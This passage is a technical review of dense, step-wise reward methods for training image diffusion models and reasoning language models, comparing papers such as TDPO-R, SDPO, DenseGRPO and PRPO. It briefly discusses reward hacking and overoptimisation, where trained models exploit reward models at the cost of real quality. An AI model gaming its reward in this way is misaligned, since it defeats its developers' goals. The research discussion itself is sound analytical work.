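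A reward at every step can make the gradient more or less noisy. The gradient multiplies each step's direction by its credit, which here is the final reward minus a baseline, so the average squared credit roughly measures the noise. Suppose outputs from some halfway point finish at 0.9 or 0.7 with equal chance. The average squared credit is 0.01 if the baseline is the expected final reward of 0.8, and 0.10 if it is a group average of 0.5. If the predicted image at the halfway point is still blurry and scores only 0.2, using that score as the baseline gives 0.37. A poor intermediate score can therefore make the gradient noisier than a group average would.

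The other option credits a step only with its immediate gain, $v_k - v_{k-1}$. Let $V(s)$ be the expected final reward from state $s$ under the current policy. In both text and image generation, the sampled action fully determines the next state, and with a terminal reward the advantage of a step is

$$A(s_{k-1},s_k) = V(s_k) - V(s_{k-1}).$$

The immediate gain equals this advantage at every possible step only if the intermediate score is the expected final reward, $V$. At the end of a run, the score and $V$ both equal $R$. If the last gain equals the advantage, the score one step earlier must also equal $V$, and the same argument applies to each earlier step. Klassen gives the related result that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by that state's potential. If the potential is $V$, the lowered value is the advantage.

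If the scores are not expected final rewards, training on immediate gains raises the next score at each step but may lower the final one. Suppose outputs that begin with the first step of Run 1 usually finish at 0.6, and those that begin with the first step of Run 2 usually finish at 0.9. The second opening is better, but its immediate gain is only 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the first, so training favours the first.

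Intermediate scores can be checked by averaging the gains from one step to the next. If each score is the expected final reward, the gains should average zero, because that expectation already accounts for every step the policy might take. But Deng and colleagues found that nearly all their samples had negative gains at late denoising steps when they used a common noise setting, so their intermediate scores were too high for the images the sampler went on to produce. This is probably because they score a single deterministic completion of each noisy image, while the training run keeps adding random noise. Subtracting a group average at each step removes an error that all the images share, but not one that varies between images.

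Savani and colleagues note that maximising the sum of the gains is equivalent to maximising the improvement in the final score. But their algorithm credits each step with only its own gain, so this equivalence doesn't justify the update unless the scores are accurate expectations. They also cite a guarantee for greedy choices, which requires that steps never lower the score (monotonicity) and that an improvement adds less when more has already gone right (submodularity). Scores drop in their example runs, which conflicts with the first condition. They don't verify the second, but they take the shrinking gains over time as a sign that something similar holds. This is weak evidence, because gains can shrink on average even if a good layout makes a later improvement more valuable.

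Generalised advantage estimation lies between the two options because it counts later gains at a discount. With a factor of 0.95 per step, the first steps of Runs 1 and 2 both get a credit of about 0.66, although their immediate gains differ threefold. Savani and colleagues tried this factor and found no significant improvement over immediate gains. That could mean their scores were already close to expected final rewards. However, their step numbers fall during denoising, so the formula in their appendix adds gains from earlier steps instead of later ones. If the code follows the formula, the experiment didn't test credit for future gains.

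### Where a benefit can come from

Potential-based shaping changes every policy's objective by the same amount, so it leaves the target distribution unchanged and can't by itself make it more varied. In the earlier example with three outputs, the target at β = 0.02 puts 98% of its probability on output C. Scoring every step leaves that at 98%, as long as the extra rewards cancel over the run.

Shaping can still affect a model that stops training before it reaches the target, because a good baseline reduces the random drift that narrows outputs. But a better baseline does not remove the extra reinforcement that frequent answers receive, because that reinforcement occurs even under exact gradients, which shaping does not change.

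Dense rewards may be more useful when every output in a group fails. If all the outputs get a terminal reward of 0, GRPO's advantages are zero. Suppose one failed proof contains a step that raises the chance of success from 1% to 5%. An accurate intermediate score gives that step a gain of 0.04, so training can reinforce it before the policy has produced a complete proof. This could help a model keep rare solutions that a limited number of samples would miss. But the scorer has to supply this information, because the final rewards in that group are identical.

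If dense rewards improve the result after training has fully converged, they must have changed the objective. A changed objective can make outputs more or less varied. Rewarding high scores early in generation could limit outputs to images that already look good at that stage, while a reward for differences between finished images could increase variety.

### DRIFT's invariance theorem

Liu and colleagues present the diversity bonus in DRIFT, their method for training image models, as potential-based shaping. Their potential $d$ is an image's average squared distance from the rest of its group, and the bonus for each denoising step is the change in $d$. They claim that, for any constant weight λ, the bonus does not change which policies are optimal.

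Over $T$ denoising steps from noise $x_T$ to image $x_0$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\gamma^T d(x_0) - d(x_T) = \gamma^T d(x_0),$$

because Liu and colleagues set the diversity of the starting noise to zero. They count it as an advantage that training never has to measure the diversity of noisy images. But the remaining term is the potential of the final state, which the end condition requires to be zero. If $d(x_0)$ were zero, the theorem would avoid this problem, but the total bonus would also be zero.

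The bonus changes the best policy, as a small example shows. Suppose a prompt has two possible images with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and the squared distance between them is 1. Without the bonus or a KL penalty, the best policy always draws the first image. Now let γ = 1 and λ = 0.2, and let the policy draw the first image 75% of the time. In a large group, the first image's average distance from the others is about 0.25 and the second's is about 0.75. Their total rewards are then 1.0 + 0.05 and 0.9 + 0.15, both 1.05. Because the totals are equal, training does not push the policy away from this mixture, which would be suboptimal without the bonus.

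The error in the proof comes at the last step. No reward follows a finished image, so its future value is zero with or without the bonus. But the proof subtracts $\lambda d$ from the future value of every state, which gives a finished image a value of $-\lambda d(x_0)$. That is correct only if $d(x_0)$ is zero.

Calling $d$ a potential function is also a problem, because a potential depends only on the state, which here consists of the prompt, the step number and the image. The same image has a larger $d$ in a group of very different images than in a group of near-copies. The method spreads probability among different images by lowering an image's bonus as that image becomes more common.

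DRIFT also departs from the theorem's conditions by capping the bonus and computing a separate advantage for it. Normalising this advantage separately changes the bonus's effective weight during training, even though λ is constant.

None of this casts doubt on DRIFT's measured gains in variety. If the theorem were correct, the bonus would leave the optimum unchanged, and the gains would have to come from finite training. A more direct explanation is that the bonus changes the objective.

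Preserving the optimum makes more sense when a bonus is only meant to help with exploration. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts exploration bonuses into a potential-based form that leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. In two grid-world tasks, this kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy. An agent looking for a key in a maze no longer needs its exploration bonus once it has learned the route, but an image generator that should stay varied after training needs a bonus that changes the final policy.

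## Step-by-step rewards in diffusion and flow models

A score for an unfinished output helps training if it is close to the expected final reward when generation continues from that point. Such a score is hard to get for images because reward models can't evaluate a half-denoised image directly.

### Scoring an unfinished image

The cheapest solution is to score the predicted clean image. At every step, a diffusion model estimates the noise $\epsilon_\theta$ in the current image $x_t$, and removing all of it at once gives

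$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ are the strengths of the clean image and the noise in $x_t$. A flow model makes the equivalent prediction from its velocity, $\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$. The sampler computes these quantities anyway, so the only extra cost is turning the prediction into pixels and scoring it.

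The prediction approximates an average over all the clean images that $x_t$ could have come from. Suppose $x_t$ could become a dog on the left or a dog on the right, and either picture would score 0.9. The average shows two half-transparent dogs and might score 0.3 because the final image is still uncertain, not because the step was bad.

Running a deterministic sampler from $x_t$ to a clean image before scoring it with the reward model avoids the blur. This takes several network evaluations per score and produces only one of the possible final images. If later random noise is equally likely to lead to an image with reward 0.9 or 0.5, the expected reward is 0.7, but a single completion might score 0.9.

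A critic can learn the average of 0.7 directly, but it needs its own training and has to adapt as the policy changes.

### TDPO-R and its learned baseline

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, use a critic. Their method is Temporal Diffusion Policy Optimization (TDPO), and the version called TDPO-R also resets part of the critic during training. The credit for the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ is

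$$R(x_0,c) - b_\phi(x_t,c),$$

where $R$ is the reward of the finished image and $b_\phi$ is the critic's prediction. The critic's training minimises the squared difference between $b_\phi(x_t,c)$ and $R(x_0,c)$.

The paper's equations describe this credit as a baseline, although the paper presents it as a new reward for each step. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the expected final reward from $x_t$. Like the critic's prediction in PPO, it depends only on the image before the step, so subtracting it doesn't change the average gradient before clipping. All the information about quality still comes from scoring finished images.

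Two details in the paper make this hard to see. First, the stated objective is to maximise the expected step reward, but with an accurate critic that expectation is zero under every policy, so the objective can't be used to rank policies. The gradient formula still works because it treats the critic's prediction as a fixed number. Second, the paper's definition of the decision process computes the reward from the image after the step, whereas the gradient formula uses the image before it. With an accurate critic, using the image after the step would make the average gradient zero, because the critic's prediction would already include the step's effect.

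The critic reuses the reward model's image encoder and adds a small five-layer network. When the team trained on HPSv2 but gave the critic the Aesthetic Score's encoder, the reward rose much less.

In experiments on Stable Diffusion v1.4, TDPO made 100 gradient updates per round of sampling, compared with 2 for ordinary DDPO. More frequent updates alone could explain faster learning, so Zhang and colleagues also ran DDPO with 100 updates and TDPO's learning rate. This sped DDPO up but made overoptimisation worse. TDPO learned faster than both versions of DDPO on PickScore, HPSv2 and the Aesthetic Score. With the number of updates and learning rate matched, the critic is a plausible cause, since a better baseline should speed up learning.

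To measure overoptimisation, the team plotted a held-out score against the training reward, which compares methods at equal training reward. TDPO and TDPO-R did better than DDPO and AlignProp, a method that uses the reward's gradient, in three tests:

- training on the Aesthetic Score and testing on ImageReward,
- training on HPSv2 and testing on PickScore,
- training on PickScore and testing on HPSv2.

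The first test is the most informative because PickScore and HPSv2 are closely related and both use fine-tuned versions of the same OpenCLIP encoder. When training used the Aesthetic Score, the advantage also held for eight animals absent from the training prompts and for four more complex prompts. The paper plots these results without a table of scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

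### Resetting the critic

TDPO-R divides the critic's neurons into active ones, whose average activation is above zero, and dormant ones, which never respond. Every ten epochs it gives the active neurons new random weights. This improved held-out scores at a given training reward. Resetting all neurons made overoptimisation worse, and resetting only the dormant ones made it worse still. In a comparison with ImageReward as the held-out score, resetting the active neurons also helped more than adding a KL penalty to TDPO.

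Zhang and colleagues attribute this to primacy bias, the tendency of a network to overfit its earliest training data. In their view, active neurons carry the bias and dormant neurons act as regularisation. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Because the critic only supplies a baseline, a reset can affect the policy only through clipping and the noise in the policy's updates. The team doesn't measure how the resets change that noise.

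In the visual comparison of variety, every fine-tuned model's images had nearly the same reward, an Aesthetic Score of about 7 (within 0.1). DDPO's images shared the same sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish", and AlignProp's shared one painting style. TDPO's included both paintings and photographs. But the comparison relies on selected images from a single random seed. It also shows variety across prompts, whereas diversity collapse concerns variety among images for the same prompt.

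### Few-step models and unstable training

A few-step model is a diffusion model trained further, through a process called distillation, to make an image in one to four steps instead of the usual 20 to 50. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) study SD-Turbo, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion v2.1, in *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, a second paper with the same first author.

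Zhang and colleagues first trained the model on its own one-step and two-step runs, using DDPO and two methods that compare pairs of runs. The reward fluctuated widely and sometimes collapsed. REBEL, one of the paired methods, also led to mode collapse on this model until they added clipping from a related method. They attribute these problems to the samples, which are poor and too similar to show which changes would help. DDPO was also unstable when they mixed runs of different lengths.

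Dense rewards can't directly help one-step runs, which have no intermediate step to score. Training on 50-step runs with a terminal reward is more stable, but it improves images made in 50 steps more than those made in one or two.

The proposed method, Stepwise Diffusion Policy Optimization (SDPO), also trains on 50-step runs, but it treats the predicted clean image at each step as a stand-in for the image the model would make if it stopped early. SD-Turbo is suited to this because distillation trained it to go almost directly to a clean image. In tests on 128 samples from the model before RL fine-tuning, the predicted and actual images were identical at one step, with an average Aesthetic Score of 6.08. At four steps, the predicted images averaged 6.01 and the actual images 5.89. The spread between images was about 0.4. These averages are close, but they don't show whether the stand-ins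 rank individual images correctly, which matters more for training.

### How SDPO assigns credit

Each round of SDPO works as follows:

1. The model generates two 50-step runs from the same prompt and the same starting noise.
2. The reward model scores three predicted clean images from each run: the first, the last and one in between, called the anchor. The anchor is the prediction least similar to the other two in the model's compressed image space.
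3. SDPO estimates the scores at all other steps by interpolation.
4. It adds up the current and later scores with a discount, then normalises the total using a running mean and standard deviation for that prompt and step.
5. It updates the model so that the run with the higher total becomes more probable relative to the other.

The interpolated score is an average of the three real scores, weighted by similarity. If the real scores are 5, 6 and 7 and the similarities are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the estimate is 13.5/2.2, or about 6.1. When the weights are positive, the estimate always stays within the range of the three real scores, so the method smooths away any peak or dip between them.

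The discounted total for step $t$, with steps counted down to zero, is

$$\hat G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t}\gamma^k \hat R_{t-k}, \qquad \gamma = 0.99.$$

This adds up scores rather than gains, which changes the objective. At the first of 50 steps, the final image's score has only 1.5% of the total weight. That would be the wrong objective for someone who wants only the 50-step image, but it makes sense for a few-step model, because the early predictions stand in for the images people will use. In the ablation, γ = 0.99 worked better than 0.9, 1 or using each step's score alone.

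For runs $a$ and $b$, the loss at each step is

$$\Big(\frac{\lambda^{T-t-1}}{\eta}\,(\rho^a_t-\rho^b_t) - (\hat A^a_t-\hat A^b_t)\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat A$ is the normalised total and $\rho$ here is the logarithm of the new policy's probability for the step divided by the old policy's. The scale η is 1, and λ = 0.99 gives the last step about 61% of the first step's weight.

The formula pushes the model towards the better of the two runs until clipping stops it. It has the form of a regression that matches the difference in log-ratios to the difference in advantages, but clipping limits each log-ratio to 0.0001 in either direction, so their difference can't get close to an advantage difference of 0.5. On fresh samples, the gradient is proportional to that of an ordinary policy gradient that uses each run as the other's baseline.

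SDPO makes 50 updates per round and shuffles the steps, so one update can include an early step from one pair of runs and a late step from another. Learning was less efficient when the steps were kept in their original order or all combined into one update.

### Three queries or fifty

SDPO scores three images per run instead of 50 to save time, but this also improved results in one comparison. With the Aesthetic Score as the reward, and judged on images generated in two steps, SDPO with three queries beat a version that scored every predicted image, both for the same number of samples and for the same computing time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring every step directly probably adds noise that destabilises the updates, while interpolation smooths it out.

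The explanation is plausible but untested. A simple test would be to score all 50 images and then smooth the scores. If the explanation is right, this should do at least as well as three queries.

The interpolated scores are also less accurate than the paper suggests. Their cosine similarity to the real scores was between 0.45 and 0.49 for the four reward models. Copying the final score to every step gave a similarity of almost exactly zero, which suggests that the team subtracted each run's average first, in which case the figure works like a correlation. By the reported distances, the squared error was only 16 to 23% lower with interpolation than with copying, so interpolation captures a broad trend but misses most of the change from step to step.

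That trend was still useful: a version of SDPO that copied the final score to every step clearly improved on the untrained model but did worse than the full method. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for dense rewards because everything else stays the same. Adding dense rewards and separate step updates to DDPO also helped, but not enough to match SDPO.

### SDPO's results and missing diversity measure

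The models trained on 45 animal names. The table gives the Aesthetic Score on four unseen prompts, such as "A dog on the moon", after the same number of training samples.

| | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo before training | 6.06 | 5.96 | 5.84 | 5.75 |
| D3PO | 6.29 | 6.21 | 6.16 | 6.12 |
| REBEL with clipping | 6.51 | 6.47 | 6.47 | 6.42 |
| DDPO | 6.64 | 6.58 | 6.60 | 6.72 |
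| SDPO | 7.06 | 7.52 | 7.87 | 8.16 |

SDPO scored highest at every length. Its lead over DDPO was smaller for the one-step images that motivated the method (0.42) than for eight-step images (1.44). SDPO also scored highest with each of the other three rewards. For PickScore at one step, DDPO ended slightly below the untrained model (22.65 against 22.69), while SDPO reached 23.02.

These results show that the reward gain carries over to new prompts, but not that the images are better by another measure. To test that, Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageReward and evaluated on the Aesthetic Score as well, and SDPO improved both. They report each baseline at the highest reward it reached, which was below SDPO's, so the comparison isn't at equal reward. The reverse test would have been harder, because training on the Aesthetic Score, the reward used in the ablations, can cause semantic collapse.

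SDPO's evaluation doesn't measure image diversity, even in the appendix. One appendix table reports reward variance: the variance of ImageReward between two-step samples was 0.006 with shuffled updates and 1.2 without. The paper treats the low variance as a sign that the model doesn't depend on a particular step order. It could equally mean that the images have become alike, or that different images all score near the top of the scale. Measuring LPIPS or DreamSim distances between images for the same prompt would help to distinguish these cases.

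### Completing the image first

SDPO can rely on one-step predictions because its base model is distilled. Deng and colleagues found these predictions too inaccurate for ordinary flow models. Their method, DenseGRPO, runs the deterministic sampler from each noisy image $x_t$ to a clean one, scores the clean image as $R_t$, and rewards the next step with the gain $R_{t-1}-R_t$. Fully denoising every intermediate image in a ten-step run takes up to 55 extra network evaluations.

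With PickScore as the reward, one-step completion did worse than Flow-GRPO's terminal reward. Two steps did better than one, and running all the remaining steps did best. Twenty training updates took 11 GPU hours with one step, 13 with two and 19 with all the remaining steps, but full completion still gave the highest reward for the same computing time.

DenseGRPO's result is compatible with SDPO's, where scoring more images made training worse, because the two experiments varied different things. DenseGRPO improved the quality of each scored image, which reduces systematic error. SDPO changed how many steps had real scores, and using fewer may have reduced random variation. A method could combine both approaches by scoring a few well-completed images and interpolating between them.

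Deng and colleagues also tried crediting each step with the score after it, $R_{t-1}$, instead of the gain, and this too beat Flow-GRPO. Each step gets a single score, not a discounted total over the run as in SDPO. The gain is this score minus the baseline $R_t$, so crediting either one gives the same average gradient before normalisation and clipping.

Subtracting $R_t$ can still reduce noise. Suppose one image begins from starting noise that usually leads to a PickScore of 24, and another from starting noise that usually leads to 22. With a terminal reward, every step of the first run gets credit for an advantage that existed before any step was taken. Using a gain instead removes that advantage from the credit. This could matter in practice because Deng and colleagues report that the ranking of images stays largely the same throughout denoising.

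### Adjusting the noise at each step

DenseGRPO also changes how much random noise the sampler adds. Flow-GRPO uses one noise setting for the whole run, which led to the mostly negative gains at late steps. Less noise at late steps gave a better balance of positive and negative gains, while more noise at early steps gave more varied rewards.

Before training, DenseGRPO tunes the noise level of each step separately. It samples many runs and counts the positive and negative reward gains at each step. If the counts are nearly equal, it raises that step's noise by 0.01, and otherwise it lowers the noise by the same amount. The tuned noise improved results, but dense rewards with the original noise also beat Flow-GRPO, so the tuning accounts for only part of the improvement.

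The table compares the two methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after equally long training with the same KL coefficients. DeQA is an automatic measure of image quality that was not used in training. Before fine-tuning, the model scores 4.07 on it.

| Training reward | Reward, Flow-GRPO | Reward, DenseGRPO | DeQA, Flow-GRPO | DeQA, DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.97 | 4.01 | 3.83 |
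| Text in images | 0.92 | 0.95 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| PickScore | 23.31 | 24.64 | 4.22 | 4.06 |

DenseGRPO had a higher training reward than Flow-GRPO but lower image quality on all three tasks. After training on PickScore, DenseGRPO scored higher on two other held-out measures, Aesthetic Score (6.35 versus 5.92) and ImageReward (1.41 versus 1.28). After training on GenEval, however, it scored lower on UnifiedReward, a preference score from a vision-language model (3.03 versus 3.18).

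Deng and colleagues acknowledge some reward hacking and suggest that a more precise signal may make it easier to overfit the reward model. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that dense rewards reach high reward with less damage. The table can't show which is right, because DenseGRPO's models reached higher rewards than Flow-GRPO's. Flow-GRPO might lose just as much quality by the time it reached a PickScore of 24.64.

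DenseGRPO's KL divergence from the reference model was slightly larger too. The authors attribute this to wider exploration. The comparison is hard to interpret because the per-step divergence depends on the sampler's noise, which differs between the two methods. The paper doesn't measure diversity.

### Normalising gains across steps

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, Savani and colleagues' method, also rewards gains. It completes each noisy image in five deterministic steps, whatever the noise level. Using one to three steps produced noisy scores that weakened training, while six to ten gave almost no further improvement. All images in a group start from the same noise, so differences in reward come only from the denoising steps.

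Stepwise-Flow-GRPO differs from DenseGRPO mainly in how it normalises gains. Suppose two images have gains of 0.3 and 0.1 at an early step, and 0.05 and −0.05 at a late one. DenseGRPO normalises each step separately, so the advantages are 1 and −1 at both steps. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO normalises all four gains together, so the advantages are 1.57 and 0 at the early step, and −0.39 and −1.18 at the late one.

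Joint normalisation preserves the larger differences at early steps, and it learned faster than separate normalisation in Savani and colleagues' ablation. However, in the example, it gives a negative advantage to the late step that improved its image, because that step's gain was below the average for the whole run. Subtracting one common average doesn't bias the gradient, but it can add noise. Savani and colleagues also tried subtracting a running average for each step, which should remove much of this noise, and found no improvement.

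In experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several reward models, the method's training reward rose faster per update than Flow-GRPO's in all four settings and ended higher in three. The method also converged faster in real time, despite generating extra completions.

Models trained with PickScore were also tested on a different measure, GenEval. At the usual guidance strength of 4.5 (a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image), the score was 0.71 with stepwise credit, 0.68 with Flow-GRPO and 0.63 before training. Most of the difference between the two methods came from counting (0.70 against 0.64) and position (0.29 against 0.24). Without guidance, both methods scored 0.60, up from 0.28 before training. These results suggest that stepwise credit speeds up learning without lowering the GenEval score, and perhaps raises it slightly. The main experiments don't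 compare diversity, and the methods aren't matched for training reward.

Savani and colleagues also propose a sampler that produces cleaner images while still adding random noise. It improved both methods, and stepwise credit still performed better. They describe the noise as strongest at the start of denoising, but the printed formula, $\sigma_t = \eta\,(t-\Delta t)\sqrt{1-t}$, gives zero noise there, at $t=1$, and peaks at about $t=0.7$ in a ten-step run. If the code follows the formula, there is no exploration in the first step, even though the layout begins to form then.

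### Training some steps more than others

If early steps produce most of the gain, training could concentrate on them without scoring unfinished images. Savani and colleagues describe two methods that do this. TempFlow-GRPO uses the final image's advantage but weights it by the noise level at each step, and Granular-GRPO trains only the first half of the steps. Both require someone to choose the weights or the cut-off in advance, whereas measuring the gain at each step determines automatically how much to emphasize it.

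Reducing a step's weight has a different effect from setting it to zero. Suppose an early step determines the layout, a late step determines the texture, and each has its own parameters. Without a KL penalty, giving the late step a tenth of the weight slows its learning, but it can still reach the best texture. With a weight of zero, the texture stays as it was before training. In a real model, the same network handles every step, so even when the late step has zero weight, training on layout changes the texture, and no reward signal at that step corrects it.

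With a KL penalty, even a small weight can change the target. If the weight applies to the reward but not to the penalty, the step behaves as though β were larger. In SQDF, for example, the discount on early rewards makes the first step's effective β more than 150 times the last step's. Joint normalisation in Stepwise-Flow-GRPO tends to do the opposite, shrinking the advantages at late steps but not the penalty, so late steps stay closer to the reference model.

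The choice probably matters for diversity, since most of the variety in the DiverseGRPO experiments arose in the early steps. Methods that emphasise these steps may quickly raise the reward and narrow the outputs, but this speed doesn't show how much variety they lose for each unit of reward. SQDF's test without the discount doesn't show this either, because it compared models at different rewards.

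## Step-by-step rewards in language models

People and language models can grade an unfinished proof without first predicting the finished text. Image scorers need such a prediction because they can't judge a half-denoised picture. For text, it is harder to decide where one step ends and what makes a step good.

### What counts as a step

In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) distinguish rewards for a whole answer, for each reasoning step and for each token. A reasoning step is usually a line or a short passage, and its reward arrives at its last token. For a model that uses tools, one step can consist of a round of reasoning, a piece of code and its output.

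Many graders find the steps by looking for markers such as "Step 1", which models don't always write. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) instead cuts the text where the entropy of the next token spikes, because spikes often fall on words such as "however" that connect one deduction to the next. It makes at most five cuts, at least ten tokens apart. With these cuts, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 64.4% on MATH, compared with 61.2% for GRPO without step scores. Cutting the text into equal lengths gave 29.8%, and random cuts gave 2.4%.

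### Training a process reward model

Later work on step-by-step rewards builds on *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People marked each line of model-written solutions to competition problems as correct, incorrect or neutral, giving about 800,000 labels, and a language model called a process reward model was trained to predict them. The team used it to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. Its picks were right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a grader trained only on final answers. The team didn't use it to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result supports using step labels to choose answers, but not for reinforcement learning.

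*Math-Shepherd* (2024) labels steps without human annotators. A model writes several continuations from the end of each step, and the share that reach the right answer becomes the step's label. If 3 of 8 continuations succeed before a step and 6 of 8 succeed after it, the estimated gain is 0.375. These estimates are noisy. When the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of 18 percentage points.

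Human labels record whether a step is correct, while the success rate measures how often continuations from that step succeed. A line that restates the problem is correct but does not change the chance of success, so adding up correctness labels rewards the policy for every such line. The success rate estimates the expected final reward, so its change from one step to the next approximates the advantage, as shaping theory requires. This works only while the continuations come from a model similar to the current policy.

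*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for not relying on process reward models to train its reasoning model. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels can be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned reward model encourages reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates training. The paper still describes process reward models as useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

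### DataPRM and the stalled run

In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied data analysis, where a model writes code, runs it and reads the result. General step graders, including one built for mathematics, missed silent errors, such as code that ran normally and saved a map but never drew a required buffer zone. They also gave low scores to useful mistakes. For example, a model may guess a column name, get an error message and correct the guess, which is a normal way to learn what a file contains.

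The paper's own grader, DataPRM, runs code to check each step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for a mistake that the model can still correct and 0 for one that ruins the answer. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the training labels using examples that people had checked. Its labels agreed with human judgement in 86 of 100 spot checks.

The team then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO. When the outcome was the only reward, policy entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 steps, the reward stopped rising and pass@3 didn't improve. When the team added DataPRM's scores, entropy stayed around 0.18, the reward kept rising and pass@3 improved. The model trained with these scores reached 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two sets of data questions, and did better on both than the model trained on outcomes alone.

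However, the new reward was half the outcome and half the average step score, and every token in an answer got the same advantage. DataPRM therefore supplied a more detailed score for the finished answer, and the experiment didn't test separate credit for each step.

That detail may explain why the run didn't stall. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and have five steps each. No steps score 0.5 in the first answer, one does in the second, two in the third and three in the fourth, and all other steps score 1. Every advantage is zero with outcome rewards alone, but the mixed reward gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training therefore continues, but the step scores alone determine which correct answers it favours.

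Low entropy is a less convincing explanation for the stall, because in Jin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the model with a final entropy of about 0.12 had the best coverage of those compared. Qiu and colleagues' two reward curves measure different quantities, so accuracy and pass@3 are the fairer comparison. The paper doesn't state how many random seeds the comparison used.

### PRPO and collapse into short answers

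Ding and colleagues report a different failure, which they call premature collapse. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step scores alone, its answers became shorter until they were meaningless strings. The term refers to the length and content of the answers, not their entropy.

They hypothesize that many slightly bad scores early in an answer can outweigh a good score later. Suppose ten opening tokens each have an advantage of −0.2 and the next token has an advantage of 1. The total is −1, so the update makes the whole passage less likely, including the good token at its end. After many such updates, the policy rarely reaches that token.

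Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is incomplete. It also doesn't show that making a passage rarer shortens answers, because another passage of the same length could replace it. Answers shrink only if training favours stopping over continuing.

Their method, Process Relative Policy Optimization (PRPO), adds the outcome to the score of each step. A token in a segment with step score $r$ gets the advantage

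$$A = \frac{r-0.5}{0.289} + (R-\bar R),$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $\bar R$ is the group's average. The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If half the group is correct, $\bar R$ is zero. Segments scoring 0.9 and 0.3 then get advantages of 2.38 and 0.31 in a correct answer, and 0.38 and −1.69 in a wrong one. A low-scoring step in a correct answer still gets some positive credit, so training doesn't discourage steps that are necessary but score poorly. But when every answer in the group is correct, $R-\bar R$ is zero, apart from the effect of a penalty on long answers. The advantages then depend only on the step scores, as they did in the run that collapsed.

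When the team normalised the step scores by the mean and standard deviation of the current samples instead of the fixed constants, accuracy rose to 64.0% and then fell to almost zero from the sixth epoch.

### Comparing the two studies

| Run | Task | Use of step scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, outcome only | data analysis | none | entropy about 0.12, no gain in pass@3 |
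| Qiu and colleagues, mixed reward | data analysis | average, half the reward | entropy about 0.18, higher pass@3 |
| Ding and colleagues, step scores only | mathematics | the whole reward, separate for each segment | meaningless short answers |
| Ding and colleagues, average added | mathematics | average added to the outcome | lower pass@k than GRPO on AIME |
| Ding and colleagues, PRPO | mathematics | added to the outcome, separate for each segment | higher pass@k than GRPO |

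The main findings don't conflict, because DataPRM's scores supplemented the outcome reward, while the collapse occurred without one. The results of the two runs that added an average step score to the outcome reward are harder to reconcile. In data analysis, this combined reward raised pass@3. In mathematics, the model trained with it solved an average of 38% of AIME 2024 problems across tests with 8 to 128 attempts, compared with 53% for GRPO.

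On AIME 2025, the two rewards scored 29% and 32%, a difference too small to be meaningful because the measurements are very noisy. GRPO's score there fell from 38% with 32 attempts to 28% with 64, even though extra attempts can't lower a true pass rate. On AMC 2023, an easier competition, the two rewards tied at 84%.

The graders may explain much of the difference. DataPRM checks a step by running code, while the grader in the mathematics study only reads the text. Pass@3 is also closer to ordinary accuracy than pass@128. The studies also used different base models, and neither varied these factors one at a time.

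Giving each segment separate credit slightly raised ordinary accuracy. On 500 MATH problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.8% with GRPO, 71.0% with the average step score added, and 72.0% with PRPO, which is five more problems than with the average step score.

### Credit from the KL penalty

A dense signal doesn't have to come from a step grader. The KL penalty already compares the policy with the reference model at every token, and Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, turn this comparison into credit. GRPO usually penalises each token in isolation, although an early token also influences which tokens come later. Their method, FRPO, therefore gives token $t$ the advantage

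$$A_t = A^{\text{GRPO}} - \beta\,(d_t + d_{t+1} + \dots + d_T),$$

where $T$ is the position of the last token and $d_j$ is the log-ratio of token $j$, the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model.

Suppose a correct answer has a GRPO advantage of 1, β is 0.1 and its three tokens have log-ratios of 0, 2 and 3. The first token is as likely as under the reference model, so a penalty based only on its own log-ratio would be zero. FRPO also counts the log-ratios of later tokens, so the three advantages become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7.

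This credit reflects drift from the reference model, not correctness. A wrong token that the reference model often writes incurs no penalty by itself, while an unusual token that solves the problem incurs a large one. FRPO therefore can't locate the mistake in a failed proof.

Yao and colleagues add the KL term only after GRPO has normalised the rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation amounts to maximising $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. A small increase in $p$ then raises this objective about five times as much at $p = 0.01$ as at $p = 0.5$. Including a KL penalty in the reward before normalisation distorts this objective because it changes the group's mean and standard deviation.

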